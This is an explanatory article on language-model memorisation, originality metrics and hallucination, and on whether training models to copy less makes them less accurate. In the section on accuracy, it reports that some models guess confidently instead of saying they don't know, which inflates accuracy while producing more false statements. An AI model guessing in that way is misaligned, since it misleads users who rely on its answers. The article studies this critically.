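# Accuracy and originality in language-model writing, and whether avoiding memorised text increases hallucination

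## What do "memorised", "original", "accurate" and "hallucinated" mean?

A large language model is a computer program that writes by predicting which word is likely to come next, using patterns learned from a very large body of text called its training data. Some of its writing repeats that text word for word, and the rest is new wording. Either kind can be true or false. Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023), in *According to*, prompted models to quote more from sources such as Wikipedia, on the premise that quoted text is not fabricated. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025), in *ParaPO*, instead trained models to copy less, because unintended copying raises problems of copyright, plagiarism and privacy and makes creative writing less creative. If copying does protect against fabrication, a model that stops copying should fabricate more.

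To test that idea, we need to separate three things that people tend to group together as a model's "memory": the exact wording it can reproduce, the facts it can state in any wording, and whether it tends to answer or decline when it lacks a fact.

### How a language model writes

Models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one, appends it and repeats the step. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same text every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature sharpens or flattens them before the draw. Suppose the only candidates after "one giant leap for" are "mankind" at 80% and "humanity" at 20%. A temperature of 0.5 changes these to about 94% and 6%, and a temperature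 of 2 to about 67% and 33%. Higher temperatures therefore give more unusual wording. The probabilities measure how likely a token is to come next, not whether it makes the sentence true.

The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, as Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, set out:

$$q(y_1,\dots,y_\ell \mid p)=\prod_{t=1}^{\ell} q(y_t \mid p,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

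Here *p* is the prompt and the *y*s are the tokens that follow it. A long exact copy is very unlikely unless the model gives each token in it a probability close to 100%. If each of fifty tokens has a probability of 99%, the model reproduces the whole passage about 61% of the time. At 90% each, it does so about once in 200 attempts.

Developers build a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across the training data. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives, so it may respond to a question with a list of further questions. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an instruction-tuned model, usually by training it on requests paired with good answers.

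Many developers then add preference tuning, which trains the model on pairs of texts so that it favours one kind over the other. Chen and colleagues paired a memorised passage *x* with a paraphrase *y* of the same meaning, and minimised this loss (the quantity that training drives down):

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right)$$

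Here π_θ is a text's probability under the model being trained, and π_ref is its probability under a reference model, normally a frozen copy from before the tuning. Each inner logarithm measures how far tuning has raised or lowered that text's probability. The function σ maps the difference between the two logarithms to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the scale. At the start, both logarithms are zero and the loss is about 0.69. Once tuning has doubled the paraphrase's probability and halved the original's, the loss (with β at 1) falls to about 0.22. The formula has no term for truth, so experimenters have to measure separately whether the model still gets its facts right when its wording changes.

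Unlearning is a different intervention, which alters a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not seen certain texts.

### Memorised text and known facts

Verbatim memorisation is a model's ability to reproduce a training passage word for word. Researchers usually test for it by giving the model the beginning of a passage and checking whether it continues exactly. The Stanford AI Lab uses the first sentence of the first Harry Potter book. When given the sentence up to "perfectly normal", most models with around seven billion parameters (adjustable numbers) continue with "thank you very much".

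*The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) distinguishes this ability, which a model acquires in training, from regurgitation. Regurgitation is the appearance of memorised text in an output, whatever the user intended. A model can memorise a passage and never output it. If a user asks for the Gettysburg Address and the model gives it correctly, that is quotation recall. Chen and colleagues point out that wanted quotation and unwanted copying draw on the same memorised text, so suppressing one can damage the other.

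An exact match does not prove memorisation. The Stanford AI Lab found that Pythia 6.9B completed a list of medical abbreviations exactly as it appeared in a single training document. An earlier version of the model, saved before training had reached that document, produced the same words, so the text was predictable without being memorised. Cooper and colleagues measured how common such cases are, using Wikipedia passages and OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public. The model reproduced 10-token endings from passages outside its training data about 24% as often as endings from passages inside it, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation at that length was not memorisation. They count a passage as memorised only when the model gives it a higher probability than it gives comparable passages it cannot have seen.

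A model can also learn a fact without memorising its wording, which Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) call factual memorisation in *FictionalQA*. For example, a model may have read only in an encyclopaedia-style article that cats see well in the dark because their eyes have more rods than ours, and still explain this in words the article never used. They note that models very often acquire facts without memorising any document that contains them.

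### How to put a number on originality

Originality here means the degree to which a text's wording does not appear in some reference body of text. It says nothing about quality. The basic tool is n-gram overlap, where an n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words or characters:

$$\text{overlap}_n(Y;C)=\frac{\text{number of n-grams in } Y \text{ that also occur in } C}{\text{number of n-grams in } Y}$$

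For example, the output *Y* might be "Neil Armstrong walked on the Moon in July" and the reference text *C* might be "Twelve people walked on the Moon in six missions". The output has eight words, so it contains six runs of three consecutive words. Three of these ("walked on the", "on the Moon" and "the Moon in") occur in the reference, so the overlap is 3/6, or 50%. With runs of five words, the overlap drops to 25%, because only one of the four ("walked on the Moon in") matches. No run of six words matches. Changing "July" to "May" makes the output false but leaves all of these figures the same.

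QUIP-Score, which Weller and colleagues introduced, is this fraction with runs of 25 characters (about five words) and a trusted source as the reference:

$$\text{QUIP}(Y;C)=\text{overlap}_{25\text{ characters}}(Y;C)$$

They mostly used Wikipedia as *C*. The score averaged 99.9% on a sample of Wikipedia pages and 17% on documents from the Pile, a large open collection of training text, so stock phrases alone give ordinary prose a score well above zero. The method misses quotations that differ in capitals or spacing, and Weller and colleagues treat the score as a lower bound on quoting.

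The Creativity Index turns the measure round and rewards wording that has no match. In the version that Chen and colleagues use, it is the average share of unmatched runs over lengths from 5 to 11 words:

$$\text{CI}=\frac{1}{7}\sum_{n=5}^{11}\bigl(1-\text{overlap}_n\bigr)$$

*AI as Humanity's Salieri* (Lu, Sclar and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the index, calculates it differently, so scores from the two versions are not comparable. For each minimum length, it takes the share of *words* that lie in no matching run of that length or longer, then adds these shares up instead of averaging them. In the Armstrong sentence, counting runs gives 75%, because three of the four five-word runs are new, while counting words gives 37.5%, because the one matching run covers five of the eight words.

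Both measures start at matches of about five words, and a match that short is weak evidence of memorisation. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that overlap on their index does not conclusively show that a model memorised a particular document. Whether the index captures creativity in any fuller sense is a separate question.

### Copied or new, true or false

If someone asks a model for a speech to commemorate the first Moon landing, the wording can be memorised or original, and in either case the content can be accurate or hallucinated.

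| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Copied** | "Here men from the planet Earth first set foot upon the Moon" (from the plaque that Apollo 11 left there) | "The Great Wall of China is the only man-made object visible from the Moon" (a widely repeated error) |
| **Original** | "Michael Collins kept the ship circling overhead while his two crewmates bagged rocks and dust" | "Michael Collins came last down the ladder and steadied the flag while Aldrin saluted" (Collins stayed in orbit) |

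A hallucination is a false or unsupported claim presented as fact, so both sentences in the right-hand column qualify. Many people would call only the Collins sentence a hallucination, because the model made it up, whereas humans wrote the Great Wall sentence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) mentions a common alternative definition like this, under which a hallucination is text that isn't grounded in the training data or the prompt. If hallucinating means departing from the training data, copying prevents it by definition, so there is nothing to test. If it means saying something false, how well copying prevents it depends on how much of the copied text is true. Kalai and colleagues observe that a model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, and neither would one that only regurgitated error-free text, but real training data contains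 errors.

The speech is meant as fact, which makes it easy to judge. Other creative writing is harder. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) is useful here because it judges a claim against a stated "reference world", with a rule for which source takes precedence when sources conflict. In its example, a model reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and, when someone asks where he lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply is wrong if the reference world is the passage, but right if it is the actual world.

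Invented details in pure fiction, such as a colony on an imaginary moon, are not hallucinations, because nobody presents them as facts about the actual world. If a character's eyes change colour between chapters, the story contradicts itself. Liu and colleagues' scheme could count this as a hallucination, but the definition above treats it as a continuity mistake, since nobody presents the eye colour as fact.

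Fiction about real people or events is less clear-cut. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a model of classical Chinese that was given the false premise that Zhang Qian, a real Han dynasty envoy, had returned from India with the art of flight. The model continued the story in flawless period style, adding a delighted emperor and a noble title that the real Zhang Qian did hold. If the text is presented as fantasy, the flying is harmless, but a reader might still take the surrounding detail for history. Any such detail that the text offers as true background can be a hallucination. The study concludes that creativity and hallucination are the same process of sampling from learned probabilities. A survey, *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), separates them by purpose, since creativity is deliberate and hallucination is usually unintended, though it acknowledges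 a grey area in creative writing. These positions are compatible because the purpose is that of the person who sets the task, and it need not affect how the model samples.

A model can still hallucinate when it writes factual prose with style, such as the Moon speech or a biography. The date, the names and who stood on the Moon all need checking, though a figure of speech such as "the whole world held its breath" does not.

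### Accuracy and the habit of guessing

Factual accuracy is the share of checkable claims or answers that are correct. Researchers often measure it with closed-book questions, which a model answers from memory alone. Open-book questions come with the source text. A low score on either type can mean two different things.

Two models could each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, one guesses wrong every time, while the other declines to answer. Both have an accuracy of 60%, but the first has produced 40 false statements and the second none. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports a similar contrast between two of the company's models, o4-mini and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini, on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

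| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Wrong, as a share of all questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined guesser | 60% | 40% | 0% | 100% |
| Imagined decliner | 60% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 33% |

The older model is slightly more accurate but makes nearly three times as many errors. Guessing raises its accuracy, because a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, while "I don't know" is never counted as correct.

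"Hallucination rate" has two meanings. OpenAI uses it for the third column, wrong answers out of all questions. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' benchmark of factual recall, uses it for the last column, which covers only what a model does when it lacks the right answer. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate by that second measure, 4%.

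The same ambiguity affects any experiment on copying. If accuracy falls from 60% to 50% after a model is trained to avoid memorised text, the model may be making up more answers or saying more often that it doesn't know, and the accuracy figure alone cannot show which. In a speech or an essay, leaving a claim out is the equivalent of declining to answer.

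## Why do models reproduce familiar text when asked for authoritative wording?

Authoritative wording is usually widely repeated. Many websites carry the same law, the same famous speech and nearly the same encyclopaedia article, so a model's training data contains many copies of each. A request for the official or expert version of something resembles the parts of that data where the next word is easiest to predict.

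### How repetition leads to copying

During pretraining, a model incurs a penalty of −log *q* at each step, where *q* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the same run of words occurs *N* times in the training data, and a particular token *w* follows it *k* times. The total penalty is lowest when

$$q(w \mid \text{context})=\frac{k}{N}$$

Almost every text that contains "Four score and seven years" continues with "ago", so the best prediction gives "ago" a probability close to 100%. But a sentence that begins "The Battle of Gettysburg was" can continue in hundreds of ways. If a hundred historians describe the battle in their own words, a model can learn the facts from all of them, but each phrasing gets only a small share of the probability.

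A real model only approximates these frequencies, and it needs a lot of repetition before it can recite anything. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) trained models with one, three and eight billion parameters and controlled how many times each passage from a set of old books appeared in the training data. With fewer than eight appearances, no model reproduced even 50 tokens exactly. With 128 appearances, the largest model continued 248 of 500 passages perfectly for 8,000 tokens, roughly a book chapter. The smallest model reproduced at most 7,000 tokens exactly, and did so for only one passage.

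A preference for particular wording can develop earlier than that. *Hubble* (2025), which introduces a set of models for studying memorisation, used pairs of sentences with the same meaning and included only one from each pair in the training data. The models began to favour that sentence after as few as four copies. The two experiments used different models and data, so the counts are not directly comparable. But a preference should come first, because a slight increase in each word's probability can favour one sentence over another while still being far too small to produce a long exact copy.

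Language models memorise only some well-known books. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books and found that most of the models had not memorised most of the books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. An older Llama model gave a probability of about 35% to the exact continuation of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. If that continuation was 50 tokens long, as in the paper's main experiments, the average probability per token was about 98%.

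### How a cue leads to a whole passage

A user's request may share only a few words with the memorised passage, or none. A simple calculation illustrates how a model can still end up reciting it. Suppose the next words will come either from the passage or from ordinary prose. The passage makes its next word certain, while ordinary prose would have the same word at that point with probability *p*. Each matching word then multiplies the odds in favour of the passage by 1/*p*:

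$$\text{odds after } m \text{ matching words}=\text{starting odds}\times\left(\frac{1}{p}\right)^{m}$$

With starting odds of 1 to 1,000 and a *p* of 10%, three matching words make the odds even and five make them 100 to 1. If the user names the source, the starting odds might be 1 to 10, and three matching words make them 100 to 1. A familiar opening also raises the starting odds. These numbers are invented, and a model need not do this calculation as a separate step, but anything that predicts text well has to behave roughly like this.

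The Stanford AI Lab traced how a model reproduces the memorised words "thank you very much" from the opening of Harry Potter. Producing "thank" depended on the name "Dursley" in the prompt, while producing "much" depended only on "thank" and "very", which the model had just written. The prompt did not have to match the book exactly, since an opening that moved the Weasleys, another family in the books, into the Dursleys' street led to the same ending.

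Xu and colleagues found that the beginning of a text is an especially strong cue for recall. Recall dropped sharply when the prompt started a little way into a passage. When models trained on a realistic mixture of data failed to recall a passage, they often produced repetitive, incoherent text. These were base models, so the result is weak evidence about whether a chatbot would invent something when recall fails.

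### Why recall is hard to separate from ordinary writing

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) found little sign that models keep memorised passages in a separate store that developers could delete without affecting anything else. Their paper, *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, is the research behind the Stanford AI Lab's account. They took partly trained Pythia models (a family with public training data) and continued training two copies of each on the same text, but one copy also saw some new passages at regular intervals. Comparing the copies shows what the model would have done without those passages.

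Models that were better at predicting text in general also memorised more. Copies of a model that started from a later stage of training memorised longer stretches, and a model with 2.8 billion parameters memorised more after 20 exposures than one with 160 million did after 40. Passages with shuffled tokens were usually harder to memorise. A single exposure had little effect, and a 6.9-billion-parameter model could reproduce at most about 12 tokens of a passage it had seen once.

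Part of each recitation also comes from general language ability. A copy of the model that had not been trained on the passages still predicted about a quarter of their memorised tokens correctly. Some words follow from grammar or idiom, as a closing bracket follows an opening one, so a model can memorise the less predictable words and fill in the rest as it would in any other text.

For the remaining tokens, Huang and colleagues transplanted internal activity (the numbers a network computes as it processes text) from the copy that had memorised a passage into the copy that had not. The second copy could then produce only the next one or two memorised tokens. In most layers, over half of the successful transplants still worked when the second copy used its own components for the computation, which had learned only from ordinary text.

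They also tested three unlearning methods on a small model. With two of them, the model still reproduced 22% of the test passages in full, and this rose to 56% when the prompts changed slightly. The third method suppressed more, but often left the model producing repetitive text. This is a reason to expect side effects from suppressing memorised wording, although the damage they describe is to the general writing quality of small base models, which is different from losing facts.

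### What happens when a prompt names Wikipedia

Weller and colleagues tested whether naming a source makes models quote it more. They added instructions such as "Answer according to Wikipedia" to factual questions, and used QUIP-Score to measure how much of each response matched Wikipedia. The models had between 220 million and 175 billion parameters and included ChatGPT, GPT-4 and several open models.

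Across models and question sets, the best instruction raised overlap by 5% to 105% in relative terms. For ChatGPT on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, overlap rose from 32.8% to 37.0%, a 13% increase. The 105% increase was for FLAN-T5 XXL, an open model, on Reddit requests for simple explanations. The instruction did not raise overlap for smaller models. Overlap was also higher when the subject of a question and its answer often appeared together in the training data, as expected if repetition drives recall.

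The method worked for other sources too. With an instruction naming the US tax code, ChatGPT's overlap with the code rose from 4.4% to 13.3% and its accuracy on tax cases from 52% to 55%. With an instruction naming PubMed, a database of medical research, overlap on one set of medical questions rose from 54.1% to 59.6% and accuracy from 48.2% to 49.6%.

The table gives some of ChatGPT's results for Wikipedia. Accuracy is the percentage of short answers that exactly matched a reference answer. TriviaQA is a set of questions written by trivia enthusiasts.

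| Added instruction | Overlap, Natural Questions | Accuracy, Natural Questions | Accuracy, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8 | 32.9 | 77.8 |
| Answer according to Wikipedia | 34.3 | 34.8 | 78.8 |
| Use only information attributable to Wikipedia | 37.0 | 33.9 | 76.6 |
| Announce a direct quote from Wikipedia | 33.8 | 27.6 | 70.1 |
| Use information from Reddit | 26.5 | 31.6 | 75.8 |
| Use no information from Wikipedia | 32.0 | 32.0 | 76.9 |

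Naming Reddit lowered overlap with Wikipedia far more than forbidding Wikipedia did. This makes sense if a source's name works as a cue, because "Reddit" suggests a different writing style, while an instruction to avoid Wikipedia still contains the word "Wikipedia".

Adding "Answer according to Wikipedia" to the plain question slightly raised accuracy on both TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Of the eight Wikipedia instructions, it was the only one that raised accuracy on TriviaQA, though four did so on Natural Questions. The gains were larger for Text-Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, whose accuracy rose by 5% to 21% in relative terms. Naming a source can therefore help, but the benefit depends on the model and the phrasing.

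The instruction that announced a direct quote lowered ChatGPT's score by 7.7 percentage points on TriviaQA and 5.3 on Natural Questions, although overlap on Natural Questions rose slightly. One possible reason is that the instruction, "I found some results for that on Wikipedia. Here's a direct quote:", commits the model to a quotation whether or not it has memorised a relevant one. Another is that ChatGPT may have put the right answer inside a longer sentence, which exact matching would count as wrong. The drop was smaller on HotpotQA, a third question set whose scoring gives partial credit, where the score fell from 35.7 to 33.1. That fits the second explanation but doesn't confirm it, because the questions are also different.

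ChatGPT gave its short answer before its explanation, and Weller and colleagues measured overlap only in the explanation. The quoted text therefore came too late to help the model find the answer, so any gain in accuracy must have come from the instruction itself. In a separate manual check, they found that responses with more overlap contained fewer hallucinations, but the table shows that raising overlap doesn't reliably raise accuracy.

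### Explanations contain more familiar text than stories

Most people who use a chatbot don't ask it to quote anything, but its answers can still contain passages that appear on the web. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave the leading chatbots of 2024 ordinary writing tasks, such as tutorials, reviews, letters and short stories. They measured the share of the output made up of strings of at least 50 characters that also appeared in a large collection of web text. The average share ranged from about 7% for Google's Gemini models to more than 15% for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus.

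Explanatory writing contained three to ten times as much existing text as creative writing, depending on the model. Encyclopaedia articles had the most, at over 27%, while half of the stories written from prompts on a Reddit fiction forum had none. Unlike a story about a newly invented situation, an article about black holes has a well-known version that a model can draw on. Claude 3 Opus, for example, reproduced 1,170 characters of Wikipedia's.

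Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to zero made almost no difference to overlap. When one token has nearly all the probability, sampling and greedy decoding usually both pick that token.

Some of this overlap is ordinary phrasing, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse". To separate memorisation from stock phrases, Aerni and colleagues asked models to write news articles about real events from before and after their training data ended. Overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events. Since the models could not have seen reports of the later events, roughly half of the overlap in news writing seems to come from the way journalists usually write.

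People repeated less text than the models did when they wrote stories and explanations, and the typical human text had no 50-character match. Film reviews were an exception, where human overlap averaged above 7% because some reviewers had copied other people's reviews.

Instructions can reduce copying as well as increase it. When Aerni and colleagues told models to write text that did not exist anywhere online, average overlap for the Llama 3.1 models fell from around 16% to around 6%. The drop was much larger than the change Weller and colleagues got by forbidding Wikipedia, perhaps because Aerni's instruction was about wording instead of a source of information. The models still occasionally copied runs of 600 to 700 characters. Aerni and colleagues did not measure whether accuracy changed.

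### Why facts depend on training text more than reasoning does

A model can work out the answer to a new sum, but it has to recall who wrote a novel. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on memorisation, describes a scale on which repeating a fact from the training data needs no generalisation, imitating someone's style needs some, and writing a new story needs a lot.

Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, looked for this difference in the Pythia models. They matched phrases in questions with related phrases in the answers, and estimated from the training data how strongly a question phrase *s* predicts an answer phrase *a*:

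$$P_{\text{data}}(a\mid s)=\frac{\text{times } s \text{ and } a \text{ occur in the same document}}{\text{times } s \text{ occurs}}$$

They then ranked the pairs by this figure and by the probability the model gave the answer phrase, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. The correlation peaked above 0.35 on TriviaQA and was not significant for translation or school mathematics. Larger models did better on all the tasks, but the correlation grew with model size only on TriviaQA.

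Wang and colleagues call this correlation memorisation. It differs from verbatim memorisation because the two phrases can be far apart in a document and the text around them can vary. A model would show the same pattern whether it was trained on a hundred different accounts of a fact or a hundred copies of one account. The result is good evidence that factual answers depend on how often the training data links a question to its answer, but it doesn't show that the model needs the original wording.

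They also used GPT-4o to rewrite the instructions that came with the questions in phrasing that was either common or rare in the training data. Pythia 12B answered 28.7% of TriviaQA questions correctly with the common phrasing and 23.2% with the rare phrasing. For OLMo 7B, another open model, the figures were 36.4% and 29.8%. The rare phrasing did slightly better on the mathematics problems, but every model scored below 8%, so the differences were tiny. Familiar phrasing in a prompt may therefore help a model recall facts. However, each task had only one instruction of each kind, and the two could have differed in other ways that affected the results.

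### Measurements on newer models

Aerni and colleagues used web text as a stand-in for training data because the companies don't publish theirs. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, searched the actual training data of three open base models, the largest being OLMo 3 32B. They counted how many outputs contained at least 50 consecutive tokens from that data.

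| What the model received | Outputs with a long copied run |
|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| A new sentence from a source similar to the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| The opening of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| No prompt | 1.9–41.4% |

The first three rows fit the account of cues, since copying increases as the prompt gets closer to the training data. The 41.4% in the last row comes from OLMo 3. When the prompt gave no subject, the model often wrote text that its training data repeats heavily, mainly code and coding exercises. Prompts could also trigger a genre's boilerplate, such as an open-access licence after a sentence from an academic article. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a smaller OLMo model, which completed many of its training documents word for word, especially licences. Such text contains few claims about the world, so copying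 it can raise a model's overlap without making its writing more accurate. Barmina and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to post-trained models.

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of AI-written research papers, provides a narrower test of recent commercial models. GPT-4o, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol each wrote papers from the titles and abstracts of published ones, some of which were probably in their training data. The new papers did not reproduce the text of the originals. The wording they shared with the originals included the full reference for a 2016 paper and a table of dataset statistics, both of which many other authors had already repeated.

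## Is copied text more accurate than original text?

A copied passage repeats any errors in its source, so copying makes a model's writing more accurate only if the source contains fewer errors than the model would make in its own words and the passage fits the question.

Few studies compare the two kinds of text directly. Most measure how much a text copies and how many errors it contains overall. If a share *c* of the claims in a text is copied, the overall error rate is

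$$e = c\,e_{\text{copied}} + (1-c)\,e_{\text{original}}$$

Suppose 5% of copied claims and 15% of original claims are wrong. Raising the copied share from 20% to 60% then lowers the overall error rate from 13% to 9%. But the overall rate also falls when a model improves at everything or gets easier questions, and either change can increase copying too. A fair test has to keep the model and the questions the same and change only how much it copies.

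### An early comparison of nine models

*An Evaluation on Large Language Model Outputs* (de Wynter, Wang and colleagues, 2023) looked for a link between copying and errors in texts from nine models, including ChatGPT, GPT-4, LLaMA and Galactica, a model for writing scientific articles. Each model wrote 75 texts, 15 for each of five kinds of prompt. Five online plagiarism checkers searched the texts for copied passages, and human annotators marked the errors.

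At least one checker found a match in 80.0% of the texts, but a majority of the checkers found one in only 39.8%. Factual errors appeared in 46.4% of the texts. On average, 82.3% of the wording was original, so a text counted as memorised could still be mostly new.

For each model, de Wynter and colleagues calculated the correlation between the share of texts with copied passages and the share with factual errors. Correlations run from −1 to +1, and a negative value means that errors tend to fall as copying rises. The average was −0.45, but individual models ranged from −0.98 for GPT-4 to +0.58 for Galactica. The researchers took the strong negative correlations as a sign that a model's ability to write factual text is related to its ability to memorise.

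These correlations rest on very little data. Five pairs of numbers per model, one for each kind of prompt, are enough to reproduce all nine. With five points, two unrelated quantities will show a correlation stronger than 0.8 in one direction or the other about one time in ten. The averages across all the models also show that the kinds of prompt were hard to compare:

| Kind of prompt | Texts with a copied passage | Texts with factual errors |
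|---|---|---|
| Famous openings | 95.6% | 21.5% |
| Blog posts | 88.2% | 52.2% |
| Scientific papers | 85.9% | 30.2% |
| Extracts from speeches and articles | 71.1% | 33.3% |
| Knowledge questions | 60.0% | 88.2% |

The scoring rules help explain the top and bottom rows. For famous openings, such as the first line of *A Tale of Two Cities*, the prompt stayed in the text the checkers examined, so nearly every text contained a match. Continuations of novels also contain few checkable claims. For knowledge questions, a failure to answer counted as a factual error, and any reply too short for a checker counted as completely original. A wrong one-sentence answer therefore scored as both original and false, even if its wording was copied.

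Without the knowledge questions, the average correlation shrinks from −0.45 to about −0.06, and the correlation is positive for five of the nine models. GPT-4's correlation remains strong at about −0.87, but it then depends on a single scientific text, the only one of 60 in which no checker found a match.

Another difficulty is that the annotators counted errors per text, so the counts do not show whether an error was in the copied part or the original part. Galactica's article on the Alaskan Malamute gave the dog's weight as up to 210 kilograms. Three checkers found copied content in the article, but its wording was about 93% original. It counted as both memorised and wrong, although the error may have been unrelated to the copied content.

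The pattern seems clearer when whole models are compared. Models that copied more tended to make fewer factual errors, with a correlation of about −0.58 when each model is one data point, or −0.79 without Galactica. GPT-4, for example, had copied passages in 94.7% of its texts and factual errors in 34.7%, while the figures for BLOOM, an older open model, were 53.3% and 49.3%.

However, a stronger model may both remember more wording, as Huang and colleagues found with Pythia, and know more facts. For example, a weak model might get half of its claims wrong and a strong one a third, with each model equally accurate in copied and original text. If the strong model also copies more, a chart of the two will show errors falling as copying rises, even though copying makes no difference to either model's accuracy.

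De Wynter and colleagues also ran an experiment that could have avoided this problem by varying the amount of copying within the same models. They told ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Text-Davinci-003 to continue famous passages differently from the originals and not to plagiarise. ChatGPT's original wording rose from 70.6% to 99.1%, and the share of GPT-4's texts that a majority of checkers flagged fell from 86.7% to 26.7%. But the results table covers only copying and originality, so it does not show whether the new continuations contained more errors.

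### Answers that quote more of Wikipedia

Weller and colleagues sorted individual answers to Natural Questions into four bands by QUIP-Score. They took 50 from each band and checked them by hand against reference answers, source passages and, where necessary, Google.

| Overlap with Wikipedia | All or nearly all quotation | Contains a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| 0–25% | 0% | 20% |
| 25–50% | 0% | 22% |
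| 50–75% | 20% | 12% |
| 75–100% | 52% | 6% |

In the two lower bands together, 21 of 100 answers contained a hallucination, and in the two upper bands, 9 of 100 did. A difference this large is unlikely to be chance, but with so few answers the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 22 percentage points.

The bands also contained answers to different questions. When a subject is widely discussed, the model has more text to quote and more chances to learn the facts, so quoting and accuracy could increase together without one causing the other. The lowest band, where answers used the most new wording, had more hallucinations than the highest, but 80% of its answers had none.

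How common an answer's wording is in the training data is a poor guide to whether that answer is right. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) used RedPajama models with three and seven billion parameters, whose 1.3 trillion tokens of training data are public. They counted how often the words of each question and answer occurred in that data, then tested whether the counts could distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

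When the model answered questions from memory, a randomly chosen question it got right had more familiar wording than a randomly chosen question it got wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The probability the model gave to its answer was a better guide to whether the answer was right.

Up to a point, answers whose wording was more common in the training data were more often correct, but those with the most common wording were often wrong. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to memorised or formulaic responses. Wording can be common because it suits many questions, and a model can then easily produce it for a question it doesn't suit. But when the model had to take a short answer from a supplied passage, answers that were frequent in the training data were much more likely to be correct.

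### Training a model to quote more

Preference tuning can change how much a model quotes on the same questions. In *Verifiable by Design*, Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024) used it to increase quotation, a method they call Quote-Tuning. Chen and colleagues did the opposite, training models to prefer paraphrases.

The researchers had Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta, write several answers to each of 20,000 training prompts from Natural Questions. They calculated every answer's QUIP-Score against Wikipedia and looked for pairs where one answer quoted clearly more than the other. The two answers also had to be similar in length, so that the model could not learn to change the length of its answers instead of quoting more. If several pairs qualified for a prompt, they kept the one with the highest average score. They chose the pairs without regard to accuracy, then trained the model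 to favour the answer that quoted more.

The average QUIP-Score on new questions rose from 34.9% to 54.5%, while answer length barely changed. Telling the original model to use only information attributable to Wikipedia raised the score to just 36.2%. The training also carried over to questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where the score rose from 26.8% to 41.4%.

In one example, the model was asked who had won the most Most Valuable Player awards in American professional basketball. Before the training, it answered LeBron James, then credited Bill Russell and Michael Jordan with five awards each. After the training, it correctly answered Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, with a record six. The share of the answer that overlapped with Wikipedia rose from 3.9% to 60.6%. The model could have given the same correct answer without quoting anything, so the example does not show that one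 change caused the other.

Zhang, Marone and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, as a broader check. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 46.6% to 51.5%. The share that were informative fell from 92.0% to 89.5%, which they suggest was because the model had become more likely to refuse to answer. Extra refusals cannot explain the rise in the combined measure, because uninformative answers do not count towards it.

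Zhang, Marone and colleagues attribute the model's improvement to the reliability of Wikipedia, the source it copied from. This explanation is especially plausible for TruthfulQA, because many of its wrong answers are things that people often repeat. A model that copied more from the web in general might reproduce more of these myths, such as the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from space, whereas Wikipedia often explains that they are false.

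The tuned model also did better on the multiple-choice version of the test, where accuracy rose from 30.2% to 32.8% on questions with one correct option. Longer quotations can't explain this improvement, because in this version the model writes nothing and only gives a probability to each option. The training may have made the model favour the kind of statement an encyclopaedia would contain, whatever the wording. It did not make the model more knowledgeable overall, since scores on four general tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points.

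All the training pairs rewarded quoting Wikipedia, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of copying from the effect of the source. Separating them would require training two more versions of the model, one to quote an unreliable source and one to restate Wikipedia in new words.

### Summaries that stay close to the source

Research on summarisation comes closer to a fair test because the model is given the source, and judges can compare the summary with it. An *extractive* summary copies phrases or sentences from the source, while an *abstractive* one puts the content in new words. A summary is *faithful* if the source supports everything in it. A faithful summary can still be false if the source is wrong.

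*FEQA* (2020), a paper on measuring faithfulness, reported that factual errors become more common as summaries copy less of their source's wording. This made progress hard to judge, since a new system might seem more faithful only because it copied more.

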